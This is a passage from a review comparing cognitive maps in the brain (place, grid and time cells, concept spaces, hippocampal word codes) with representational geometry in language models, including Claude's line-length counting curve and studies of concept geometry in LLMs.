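The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, although a linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance in these averages. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length in only a few dimensions. A straight line would require some very long vectors to fit 150 distinguishable steps, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

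The curve also lets attention compare the count with the line width. As a simplified version, suppose the model places both on a circle, with the count $i$ at $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ and the width $w$ at $(\cos\omega w, \sin\omega w)$. An attention head can rotate the count by an angle $\omega\varepsilon$ before taking the dot product, which gives

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(\omega\,(w - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

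The score is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width were each a single number, their product would just grow with both.

The real curve is more complicated, but some attention heads treat it in much the same way. In the activations, the directions for character count and line width have a similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

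Interventions confirm that the model uses the count. Removing the curve's main directions strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues also created what they call a visual illusion. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the predicted line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were related to code.

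They compare the ten features to place cells on a straight track, and the features for remaining space to boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. They accept that the analogies aren't perfect. Time cells are at least as close a match. The count restarts with every line, just as a time cell sequence restarts with every interval, and in both cases the fields that come later are wider.

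A more basic difference is that a place cell is a neuron, while these features are directions that the researchers' method picked out. Gurnee and colleagues point out that one can also describe the same representation as a continuous curve. A method that looks for sparse features would probably cut any such curve into overlapping pieces. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped responses in other models, but it also used sparse autoencoders. The evidence that Claude counts characters is excellent, but the features' resemblance to place cells adds little to it.

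### Grid cells from a navigation task

Neuroscientists had long built networks that path-integrate with grid cells, but they wired in the connections that produce the lattice. In a less biased test, researchers train a recurrent network, which updates its internal state at every step, to report a simulated animal's position in a square box from the animal's velocity. They then check whether any of the network's units fire in a lattice.

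Cueva and Wei (2018) found square lattices in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*. Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal (also called triangular) lattices in *Nature* the same year. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed an explanation for the different patterns in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). The later paper reports that the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, and that their activity usually froze when the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been removed.

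Sorscher and colleagues trained their networks to produce the activity of simulated place cells. When the place cells had broad firing fields, the hidden units developed square lattices. Adding a ring of inhibition around each field led to irregular patterns. With this ring in place, preventing negative activity in the hidden units led to regular hexagonal lattices. A small penalty on large weights helped the network keep track of its position beyond the walls of the training environment.

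The same three patterns appeared in three different architectures, which supports the theory that the place cell code and the constraint against negative activity determine the lattice. One of these architectures, Dordek and colleagues' network, does not path-integrate, yet the 2023 paper's first highlight attributes the result to networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing".

### Thousands of networks, few grids

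Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, settings and training targets (the outputs a network must produce). Most learned to locate the animal to within 10 cm in a box 2.2 metres wide. But Schaeffer and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of these successful networks had possible grid cells, even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough grid score to be counted.

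That percentage depends on which settings the researchers included, so it isn't the probability that path integration produces grid cells. The differences between targets are more informative.

| Training target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, or a distance and an angle | None |
| Place cells with a single Gaussian hill | Almost never |
| A narrow hill minus a wide one | 1 of 1,086 runs did as well as the target in the next row |
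| The same, with each hill's total activity set to one | Often, at suitable widths |
| The same, with varied widths and several fields per cell | None |

Only one run succeeded, and two repeats of it with different random seeds failed. The last row is the most relevant to the brain, because the fields of real place cells vary in width and many cells have several fields. Networks trained on the target in that row located the animal just as accurately.

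A short calculation shows why the inhibitory ring matters. Let the narrow hill have width $\sigma$ and the wide one $2\sigma$, each with a total of one. The strength of a wave with wave number $k$ in this target is

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}.$$

This is zero for a flat pattern ($k=0$) and largest at $k \approx 0.96/\sigma$, so the target favours waves about $6.5\sigma$ long. With $\sigma = 12$ cm, the wavelength is 78 cm and the lattice points are about 91 cm apart. The narrow hill alone gives the first term, which is largest at $k=0$ and so favours no particular wavelength.

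The researcher's choice of target width therefore also determines the lattice spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues found this in their trained networks. Nearly all the networks learned only one spacing, whereas rats have several.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grid cells emerge robustly in exactly the conditions their theory predicts. On this view, the absence of grid cells in networks trained on other targets confirms the theory.

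Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that they had objected to papers crediting path integration with a result that came from the target, not to fine-tuning. They also disputed the theory's accuracy, because networks with suitable targets developed grids only some of the time, and preventing negative activity raised scores for square lattices more than for hexagonal ones.

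Sorscher and colleagues found that the result held for target widths from 11 to 13 cm, while Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 cm and found that it was highly sensitive to width. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same sensitivity in networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply. Sorscher and colleagues had also released code that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian targets. The lattices disappeared with little or no dropout, which switches off random units during training, but the network path-integrated as well as before.

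*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the dispute. (Whittington also helped develop TEM.) They don't consider fine-tuning a fatal objection, because the brain could have the right settings. The more serious problem is that nobody has observed place cells with the required inhibitory ring, and simple Gaussian fields fit the recordings better.

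Their review also explains that adding path integration to a model aligns its grid lattices. The cells in a real module share one lattice, shifted from cell to cell, so the active cell and the animal's next step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. This rule fails in models that only encode position, like that of Dordek and colleagues, because they produce lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart. To produce several modules, a model also needs a code for position that a nonlinear decoder can read accurately.

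Path integration alone therefore doesn't produce grid cells, but it explains one of their properties that encoding alone does not. The best evidence that grid cells serve path integration comes from animals. In one experiment, removing a receptor from regions next to the hippocampus disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and impaired path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call such evidence specific and strong. Sorscher and colleagues cite the same experiment but stress that grid cells are hard to separate from the rest of the medial entorhinal cortex.

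A reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* identified a difficulty with using trained networks to explain grid cells. A network can test what grid cells are for if researchers already know the brain's constraints, or help find those constraints if they already know what grid cells are for. The disputed studies tried to establish both at once, so a lattice could appear to confirm a wrong function when a convenient constraint had helped produce it.

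### Spatial cells without navigation

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for spatial cells in networks built to recognise objects. They placed a simulated agent at 289 locations in a virtual laboratory, captured its view in 24 directions at each one, and fed the images to the networks.

Many units met criteria for place cells, border cells or head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way. Linear decoders trained on 30% of the locations could also predict the agent's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall at the remaining locations, with much less error than guessing. Even networks with random weights contained such information. Views from nearby places look alike, so a unit that responds to an image from one place will often respond to images from neighbouring places.

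Luo and colleagues then removed the units with the strongest spatial responses. Even when they removed many of these units, the decoders did about as well as when they removed random units. Removing the units that the decoders weighted most heavily reduced performance more. Luo and colleagues conclude that spatial cells may be by-products of any complex system and have no special role in spatial cognition.

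The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Luo and colleagues retrained the decoders after each removal, so the decoders could switch to other units carrying the same information. This shows that the information is redundant, but not how removing the units would affect a system that already relies on them. The networks also had no navigation task, so the experiment could not test whether removing the units impairs navigation.

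The journal's reviewers raised further objections. Place cells and head-direction cells keep working in the dark, when a purely visual network has no useful input. Most of the spatial units in the networks depended on which way the agent faced, unlike many cells in the hippocampal formation. Some of the border units may simply have responded to a wall seen from one angle. The study didn't report grid cells, which are harder to explain by similarity between views. One reviewer added that a control has to be compared with the brain quantitatively, since random networks might have fewer or less reliable spatial cells.

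Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. This is useful because an experimenter who finds a unit with a firing field should first check how many such units a random network would have. But experiments on animals already go beyond firing fields. Robinson and colleagues changed where mice licked by stimulating place cells, and stimulating a by-product with no role in behaviour shouldn't have that effect.

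### What a claim of resemblance needs

One control is an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. It shows what the inputs and the scoring method produce without learning. Smoothed noise is a similar control for lattices. Either control can score above zero, as long as the trained network scores much higher, as TaxiGPT did.

If a place-like or grid-like pattern disappears when the network learns the same task with a different output, the task doesn't explain the pattern. The reverse test is to train the network on a different task. Place-like units also appear in networks that only recognise objects, so a spatial task doesn't explain them either. TEM-t learns to predict objects, so the objection about place cell targets doesn't apply to it, but its lattices could depend on other choices.

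Researchers should test the units by removing them while keeping the rest of the system fixed, measuring the system's own behaviour, and comparing the result with that of removing random units. The character count in Claude passes this kind of test more clearly than the space neurons in Llama-2 do.

Predicting recordings from the brain is not a substitute for these controls. In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues found that path-integrating networks predicted activity in one mouse's medial entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice's recordings did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects how many dimensions the networks' activity has, which they measured by

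$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2},$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the variance along principal component $r$. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, $D$ is 10. Networks with a higher $D$ tended to predict the mouse data better, perhaps because a regression has more patterns to combine. The evidence is only a correlation, but comparing networks with the same $D$ would be a useful further control.

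It is harder to predict new results than to reproduce known ones by choosing convenient settings. Older, hand-wired models of grid cells predicted that pairs of cells would keep their relationships across environments and behavioural states. Experiments later confirmed this, including during sleep. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that trained networks should meet the same standard.

### Counts, lattices and views on the four tests

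Claude's character count has a clear layout, because neighbouring counts lie next to each other on the curve, and the interventions show that the model uses it. The model reuses the count for any text and for every line width Gurnee and colleagues tried, from 15 to 150 characters. The evidence on inference is weaker because the training text contained many widths and no experiment withheld one. The count is one-dimensional, so it can't support the shortcuts that make a map of a city useful.

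The path-integrating networks need an internal layout of the box to output positions reached by new routes. Some of Sorscher's networks can also track position beyond a removed wall, which is a good example of inference. But networks without lattices locate the animal equally well inside the box, so these successes aren't evidence that the lattice is necessary.

The vision networks pass only a weak version of the layout test. Their decoders estimate locations that lie between those they were trained on, but the networks don't use these estimates to navigate.

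## Maps of abstract concepts in the human brain and concept geometry in language models

Tolman's idea of a map extended beyond physical space. In 2018 Bellmund, Gärdenfors, Moser and Doeller proposed that the hippocampal formation also maps "cognitive spaces", whose dimensions can be any features that vary continuously. A space of chairs, for example, could have height and softness as its dimensions. A concept such as "armchair" would then be a convex region of this space, so anything halfway between two armchairs would also be an armchair.

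Language models also represent concepts geometrically, usually in thousands of dimensions. Researchers have recently begun to compare these representations directly with those in the human brain by recording from single hippocampal neurons while people listen to stories.

### Sounds, birds and social rank

The clearest animal evidence comes from a 2017 experiment in which Aronov, Nevers and Tank trained rats to raise the pitch of a tone with a joystick and let go when the pitch reached a target range. Neurons in the hippocampus and the medial entorhinal cortex fired at particular frequencies, and some of these neurons acted as place cells or grid cells when the rats ran around inside a box. The neurons responded much less when the experimenters played the tones without the task. But the pitch always rose during the task, so a cell that fired at a particular frequency also fired at a particular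 stage of the task. The experiment shows that spatial cells take part in a task with no travel through space, but not that they form a map of sound that would support shortcuts.

In 2016 Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens looked for a two-dimensional map in the human brain. According to *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, participants watched a picture of a bird whose neck and legs changed in length. Each bird is a point in a space whose dimensions are neck length and leg length, and the ratio of the two changes gives a direction. If only the neck grows, the bird moves along one axis, and if both grow equally, it moves at 45 degrees. Participants learned to match certain birds with Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change for one second, imagined it changing in the same way for four more seconds, and chose the symbol that matched the bird it would have become.

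In studies from 2020 and 2021, Seongmin Park and colleagues had participants learn how 16 people ranked in popularity and competence, but only from comparisons between people one rank apart on one of the two scales. In the scanner, participants then used both scales to make decisions about pairs they had never compared. In the 2020 study, activity patterns in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex were more alike for people who were closer together in a straight line on the two-dimensional grid of popularity and competence. Two people who differ by three ranks in popularity and one in competence are $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx 3.2$ apart. The participants had never seen this grid, so they must have combined the separate comparisons themselves.

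### The six-fold signal

The bird study and the 2021 rank study both reported a signal thought to come from grid cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a huge number of neurons, so it can't show one cell's lattice. But a triangular lattice has axes 60 degrees apart. If activity depends on whether a person moves along an axis or between two axes, it should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement $\theta$ goes round a full circle:

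$$y(\theta) = \beta_0 + A\cos\big(6(\theta-\phi)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the orientation of the person's grid. Researchers estimate it by fitting $\beta_c\cos 6\theta+\beta_s\sin 6\theta$ to part of the data, since the ratio of the two weights gives $\phi$. They then test whether activity in the remaining data is higher for directions aligned with that grid. They need separate data for this test because even pure noise has a best-fitting orientation. *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space*, for example, estimated the orientation from 11 trials and tested it on the twelfth. For a grid with $\phi = 10$ degrees, the predictions are as follows.

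| Direction of movement | Angle to nearest grid axis | Predicted change in signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0° | +A |
| 25° | 15° | 0 |
| 40° | 30° | −A |
| 55° | 15° | 0 |
| 70° | 0° | +A |

Constantinescu and colleagues found this pattern in several regions, including the entorhinal cortex, and its orientation was consistent in sessions more than a week apart. *Grid-like Processing of Imagined Navigation* (Horner, Bisby and colleagues, 2016) found it when people imagined walking a route, with a similar orientation to when they navigated the same route in virtual reality. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* later reported it for changing values, and *Hippocampal-entorhinal cognitive maps and cortical motor system represent action plans* reported it for combinations of actions. The main strength of this evidence is that few explanations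 besides grid cells predict a pattern that repeats every 60 degrees.

### Why the signal is indirect

The link from grid cells to the fMRI signal is less obvious than it looks from the formula. The lattices of a module's cells are shifted relative to one another, so the cells' total activity should be the same everywhere and in every direction. Something else must make the fMRI signal depend on direction.

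The six-fold signal might arise because many grid cells also prefer a direction of movement, and these preferences line up with the grid axes. It might also come from fatigue, since movement along an axis passes through the same cells' firing fields at shorter intervals, so those cells might respond less. Fatigue would lower activity along the axes instead of raising it, but the analysis would still find a six-fold pattern, with an orientation 30 degrees off. In 2024 Bin Khalid and colleagues simulated such explanations and concluded that direction preferences aligned with the axes fit best, but they also found that the size of the signal depends considerably on the paths people take. Researchers have rarely recorded grid cells directly in people, so they can't easily check these assumptions.

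Some searches for a grid-like code have failed. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* had people listen to sounds that moved between vowels, which also form a two-dimensional space, and found no dominant symmetry of any order in their brain activity. This is only mild evidence against a grid for vowels, because the study measured electrical activity at the scalp, where signals from the entorhinal cortex are weak. The results suggested that the brain instead represents vowels by their phonetic features.

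Most concepts also have more than two dimensions. *Can we study 3D grid codes non-invasively in the human brain?* (Kim and Maguire, 2019) found that an fMRI analysis based on direction was sensitive to one type of three-dimensional grid, so a missing signal wouldn't rule out every kind of grid. The brain can also represent conceptual directions without a six-fold code. *The neural representation of absolute direction during mental navigation in conceptual spaces* found that regions including the precuneus and the retrosplenial cortex responded less when people repeated a direction while moving mentally between word meanings. These regions seemed to represent the direction itself, unlike a six-fold code, which can't distinguish directions 60 degrees apart.

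### Categories and hierarchies in language models

Language models have to represent categories with no obvious order, such as mammals, birds and fish, as well as gradual changes, such as one bird shape turning into another. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), by Kiho Park and colleagues, proposed a geometry for such categories. A model scores each possible next token by comparing that token's vector with the model's final activation. Park and colleagues studied these token vectors after rescaling the space so that the vectors varied equally in every direction.

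In their account, each concept has a vector $\ell$ that the words for its members share. Changing "mammal" to "bird" should not affect whether the word names an animal, so the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal":

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0 .$$

The alternatives within a category then form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Three kinds of animal make a triangle, and four make a tetrahedron. Kiho Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma and Llama 3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts words into hierarchies. They reported that the models' geometry matched the predictions.

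An ICLR blog post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that much of this would be true of any sets of words in such a high-dimensional space. A simplified case shows why. Suppose 100 word vectors are all at right angles to one another and have length $r$. Call their average $m$, and let $m'$ be the average of any 20 of them. Then

$$m\cdot m' = \frac{r^2}{100} = m\cdot m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m\cdot(m'-m)=0 .$$

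The equation holds whether the 20 words are mammals or a random selection. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the predicted angles alone are weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. Polytopes are no better evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

The evidence from words left out of the estimates withstands this objection. Kiho Park and colleagues found that a concept's vector also picked out category members they hadn't used to compute it, which would not happen with a random set of words. The models therefore have shared directions for categories, but the right angles and polytopes are weaker evidence of how the models organise hierarchies. These structures also differ from the spaces of Bellmund and colleagues, in which distance is meaningful at every point between two examples of a concept.

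### Separate axes for context

Neuroscientists use a similar idea of geometry for tasks with hidden rules. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in neurosurgical patients who chose responses to pictures under a rule that reversed from time to time without warning. A patient who realised the rule had reversed after one error could reverse the responses to all the other pictures without relearning each one.

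To test whether neurons represent the rule separately from the picture, take the average activity $h(s,c)$ for each picture $s$ under each rule $c$. The change between rules for one picture is

$$d_s = h(s,2)-h(s,1).$$

If the brain has one axis for the rule, the changes in neural activity between rules are parallel for all pictures. The parallelism score is the average cosine between these changes. A related method trains a decoder to tell the rules apart using some pictures and tests it on others.

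Suppose there are two pictures, A and B, and two rules. When the rule reverses, the activity for A changes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and the activity for B changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Both changes are (0, 1), so the parallelism score is 1, and a decoder trained to identify the rule from A's activity also works on B. If each of the four combinations of picture and rule instead has its own axis, a decoder trained on all four can still identify the rule perfectly. But the two changes are then at right angles, so a decoder trained only on A performs at chance on B.

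Courellis and colleagues found the first kind of geometry in the hippocampus only after patients had learned to infer the rule. The geometry was similar whether patients learned by trial and error or from verbal instructions. No other region they recorded from represented several task variables this way at once.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) converted a task of this kind into text. The model saw one of four made-up words, answered "left" or "right", and received $25, $5 or nothing. Zeng and Wang called a session "inference present" if, after an error revealed a reversal, the model did better than chance on the first new word. The table gives their results for the hidden context in Llama and Qwen models, averaged over pairs of words.

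| How well the activations represent the context | Inference absent | Inference present |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Decoding accuracy on new words | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

Word identity was decodable with about 99% accuracy in both kinds of session, so the improvement was specific to the context. The improvement was clearest in the later layers. Similarity in meaning can't explain this result, because the words had no meaning.

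The models resemble the hippocampus less closely than Zeng and Wang suggest. Before each new word appeared, a decoder generalised across conditions with about 90% accuracy in sessions without inference, compared with 93% in sessions with it. The models therefore had much of the geometry even when they weren't using it to infer. In the hippocampus, abstract coding of the context at that stage was more specific to sessions with inference. The prompts also differed between the two kinds of session, because a model that infers the rule makes fewer errors and so has more rewards in its text history.

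Zeng and Wang report that people and models recovered from reversals in very similar ways in the sessions with inference. But they selected those sessions for quick recovery, so some similarity was guaranteed. Only 16.2% of the base models' sessions qualified, and up to 5% could have qualified by guessing.

Their interventions are more informative. Further training on examples of the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and the parallelism score for context from 0.48 to 0.64, but that shows only that learning the task changes both. In a second experiment, they trained the models only to make each variable's changes more parallel, not to predict text from the task. Inference then appeared in 43.2% of sessions, and accuracy on the crucial trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Applying this objective to the early layers improved accuracy by only 0.05, compared with 0.21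 for the later layers.

This is fairly good evidence that the geometry helps the models make inferences. However, the training objective used the correct context labels, so it also gave the models information about the task's hidden structure. Repeating the training with scrambled labels would show how much the improvement depends on making the right directions parallel.

### Word meanings in hippocampal neurons

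The direct comparisons with language models, like the human recordings of time cells, come from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded from hundreds of neurons while patients listened to stories. Pairs of words with more distant vectors in BERT, an early transformer, evoked less similar patterns of activity across the neurons. With Word2Vec, which gives a word the same vector in every context, the relation was reversed.

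That control is important because a simple list of word similarities would not reproduce the result. It is also puzzling because Word2Vec measures similarity of meaning reasonably well, so a map of meaning should still match it to some extent. *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations* cites an earlier study in which hippocampal rhythms did track distances between words in Word2Vec. The results of imaging studies also depend on the choice of vectors. *Semantic encoding of trauma memories in the hippocampus among individuals with PTSD* criticises a study that averaged Word2Vec vectors over whole narratives and appeared to find no representation of the narratives' meaning in the hippocampus.

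*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2026), a larger study from the same group, covers 498 neurons in 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts containing 7,346 words, according to Yan and Hayden's summary. Distances between the neurons' responses to nouns correlated with distances between those nouns in GPT-2, and the match improved as the researchers included more neurons. Individual neurons responded to many unrelated words. The researchers sorted the neurons' responses into 13 groups, and only one group had top words that were more similar in meaning than expected by chance.

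This looks quite different from the "concept cells" that researchers found earlier, which respond to one person or thing in many pictures. But concept cells don't always follow similarity of meaning either. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!*.

Yan and Hayden also report that each neuron's preferred words form separate clusters, which are spaced more evenly than chance but show no hexagonal symmetry. The lack of hexagonal symmetry is only weak evidence against grid cells, because these neurons were in the hippocampus and grid lattices are regular mainly in two dimensions. The even spacing is also hard to interpret, because the clusters depend partly on how nouns are distributed in GPT-2's vector space. Yan and Hayden fitted each neuron's responses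 to 100 components of GPT-2's vectors and used the fit to predict its response to 50,000 nouns. Such a prediction rises steadily along one direction in that space. The best comparison would be simulated neurons with random weights on the same components.

It is also unclear how specific the code is to the hippocampus. Zhu and colleagues found that changes in meaning, such as "boy" to "girl", had consistent directions in neural activity in the hippocampus and two regions of the frontal lobe. Such changes also have consistent directions in word vectors, where adding the step from "boy" to "girl" onto "king" leads to "queen". *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports neurons in the prefrontal cortex that are selective for word meanings. Hippocampal neurons also respond to more than meaning. In *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information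 in the human hippocampus*, Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied ten patients and found that some neurons preferentially tracked the sound of speech.

### Attention or lingering activity

Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, tested whether hippocampal neurons combine words in the way attention does. They modelled the response to word $t$ roughly as

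$$r_t \approx B\Big(e_t+\sum_{j<t} a_{tj}\,e_j\Big),$$

where $e_j$ is the vector for word $j$ without context, $a_{tj}$ is the weight of an earlier word and $B$ translates word vectors into firing. A weighted sum like this fitted the recordings, and the weights correlated with a language model's attention weights. The neurons also carried information about a word's position in its clause.

A weighted sum can arise without anything like attention. If 60% of the response to each word lingers when the next one arrives, the response to a word will include the previous word with a weight of 0.6 and the one before that with a weight of 0.36. Neighbouring words also tend to have related meanings. This kind of overlap over time is the main concern in a detailed and generally positive review of the preprint (*Open reviews*, 2026). The reviewer notes that the study estimated chance by shuffling individual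 words, which destroys the overlap and could make the real data look too impressive. Shifting the whole recording in time, or testing on a story left out of the fit, would be stricter. The match with attention weights is harder to explain this way, but attention may also favour recent words. Comparing only words at the same distance from the current word would remove that problem.

The effects are small. The reviewer questioned one result, reported as $z = 0.65 \pm 1.5$ with $p = 0.004$. If 1.5 is the standard deviation of a roughly normal distribution, the average effect can be reliable, but about a third of the individual values would be negative. The reviewer also suggested replacing "semantic" with "linguistic" in the title, because word position has little to do with meaning. *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus* (2026), probably the revised version, makes that change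 and describes the hypothesis in terms of "structural composition".

Other recordings, however, suggest that context has little effect on these neurons. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients learned two stories about the same person or place. During learning, 97% of the neurons that responded to that person or place did so regardless of the story, and during recall all of them did. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* studied 3,109 neurons in 16 patients and found only 50 that responded to particular combinations of a picture and a question. Most of the relevant neurons represented either the picture or the question.

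Yan and Hayden, by contrast, found that about a quarter of the neurons they recorded showed an effect only in a model that let context change the response to a word's meaning. They suggest that isolated pictures favour dedicated cells, whereas fast natural speech favours mixed ones. They may be right, but the studies also used different analyses. Recording the same neurons while people see concepts as pictures and hear the same concepts in stories would test this explanation.

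### Two languages on one map

The best evidence that hippocampal neurons preserve a layout of meanings comes from bilinguals. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes a *Cell* study that recorded hundreds of neurons in four people who had spoken English and Spanish since early childhood. A few percent of the neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, but most had unrelated preferences in the two languages. Even so, when two English words evoked similar patterns of neural activity, their Spanish translations tended to evoke patterns similar to each other.

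Both can be true because a rotation $R$ changes every neuron's part in the pattern but leaves distances alone:

$$\|Rx-Ry\| = \|x-y\| .$$

The rotation from Othello to Iago in MetaOthello worked in the same way. Yan suggests that the rotation in the brain lets the languages share meanings without interfering with each other. The layout of meanings in the brain also matched that in multilingual BERT, although BERT relied more on spelling.

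Word statistics offer a simpler explanation for the match than Yan's suggestion that brains and language models may have found the same good way to represent meaning. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues trained static word embeddings separately on English and Spanish text and found that a linear map from one set to the other could translate many words. The layouts matched because people write about similar things in both languages. A brain and a language model can likewise have matching layouts of the same meanings without sharing a mechanism.

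The layout is also only partly stable across stories. Yan and Hayden compared the distances between the same nouns in different stories and found an average correlation of 0.21, compared with almost zero for mismatched words. Noise in the recordings must account for some of the gap between 0.21 and a perfect correlation.

### From word vectors to a person's map

Researchers can also use language-model vectors to study human thought without claiming that the brain works like the model. Nour and colleagues first had to transform the vectors, because the distances between them didn't follow the plot of Cinderella. People paused longer before moving to an event that was farther away in the transformed space. This held even after accounting for distance between the original vectors, so the new distances reflect something about how people organise the story that similarity of wording does not.

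Some of this organisation carried over to new material. Classifiers trained on the events of Cinderella put accounts of daily routines into roughly the right order, and classifiers trained on daily routines did the same for Cinderella. But the classifiers learned from labels for the story's events, so the structure that matches human thought came partly from the researchers' knowledge of the task.

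### Similar meanings or the same map

The word studies mainly show that hippocampal activity and language models both reflect similarity of meaning. Franch and colleagues' control makes it unlikely that static word similarity alone explains the hippocampal activity, but *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* found that contextual vectors also outperform static ones in a frontal language area. A correlation with BERT or GPT-2 is therefore not evidence of anything specific to hippocampal maps. These experiments also have not disturbed the neurons to test whether people then misunderstand a word in the way its position on the map predicts.

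The reversal task comes closer to showing a shared computation. Its made-up words have no meanings for the two systems to share, and both systems represent the hidden context in a form that applies to new items. The task itself may explain this similarity, because every response reverses between its two contexts, and a single context axis is an efficient way to handle that. The similarity is still more useful than a match between word lists, because it concerns a structure that both systems had to learn.

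The experiment on social rank gives the best human evidence for two of the tests of a cognitive map, layout and inference, because people combined comparisons into a grid they had never seen. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* provides evidence of reuse, since directions through one set of imaginary molecules produced entorhinal patterns similar to those for aligned directions through another set. All of this evidence is correlational. The evidence of use is better for language models, because Zeng and Wang changed the models' geometry and improved their inferences, but nobody has shown that a model can reuse its context axis in a different task.

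Researchers could make a stronger comparison by teaching people and a language model the same new relations among familiar words, choosing relations that conflict with the words' usual meanings. If both came to represent "spoon" and "tiger" as close together, and both used that link to answer questions about pairs they hadn't seen, similarity of meaning could not explain the match between them.

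## The argument that brains and language models converge

Some researchers think that the matches between brains and language models have a general cause. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Systems that learn from the same world encounter the same statistical patterns.
2. Only a few ways of representing those patterns allow good predictions across many tasks.
3. Large networks that predict well, and perhaps brains, therefore reach similar representations.

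Brains and language models can be similar in geometry, algorithm or function. Two systems have a similar geometry if items that are close together in one are close together in the other. They have a similar algorithm if they compute their answers by the same steps, and a similar function if they use the representation for the same purpose. Nearly all the evidence for convergence concerns geometry, but systems can share one kind of similarity without the others. Claude's representation of the number of characters in a line has a geometry like that of place cells on a track, but Claude uses it to decide when to break the line. Othello-GPT and a rat in the dark both keep track of a changing situation, but Othello-GPT does so mostly by going back over the whole list of moves.

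### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known version of the argument. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The pictures and sentences that networks learn from correspond to the shadows.

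To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues find each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in both and count how many are the same. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in networks $A$ and $B$, the score for $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

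The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, the two models share an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours among 1,024 items, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

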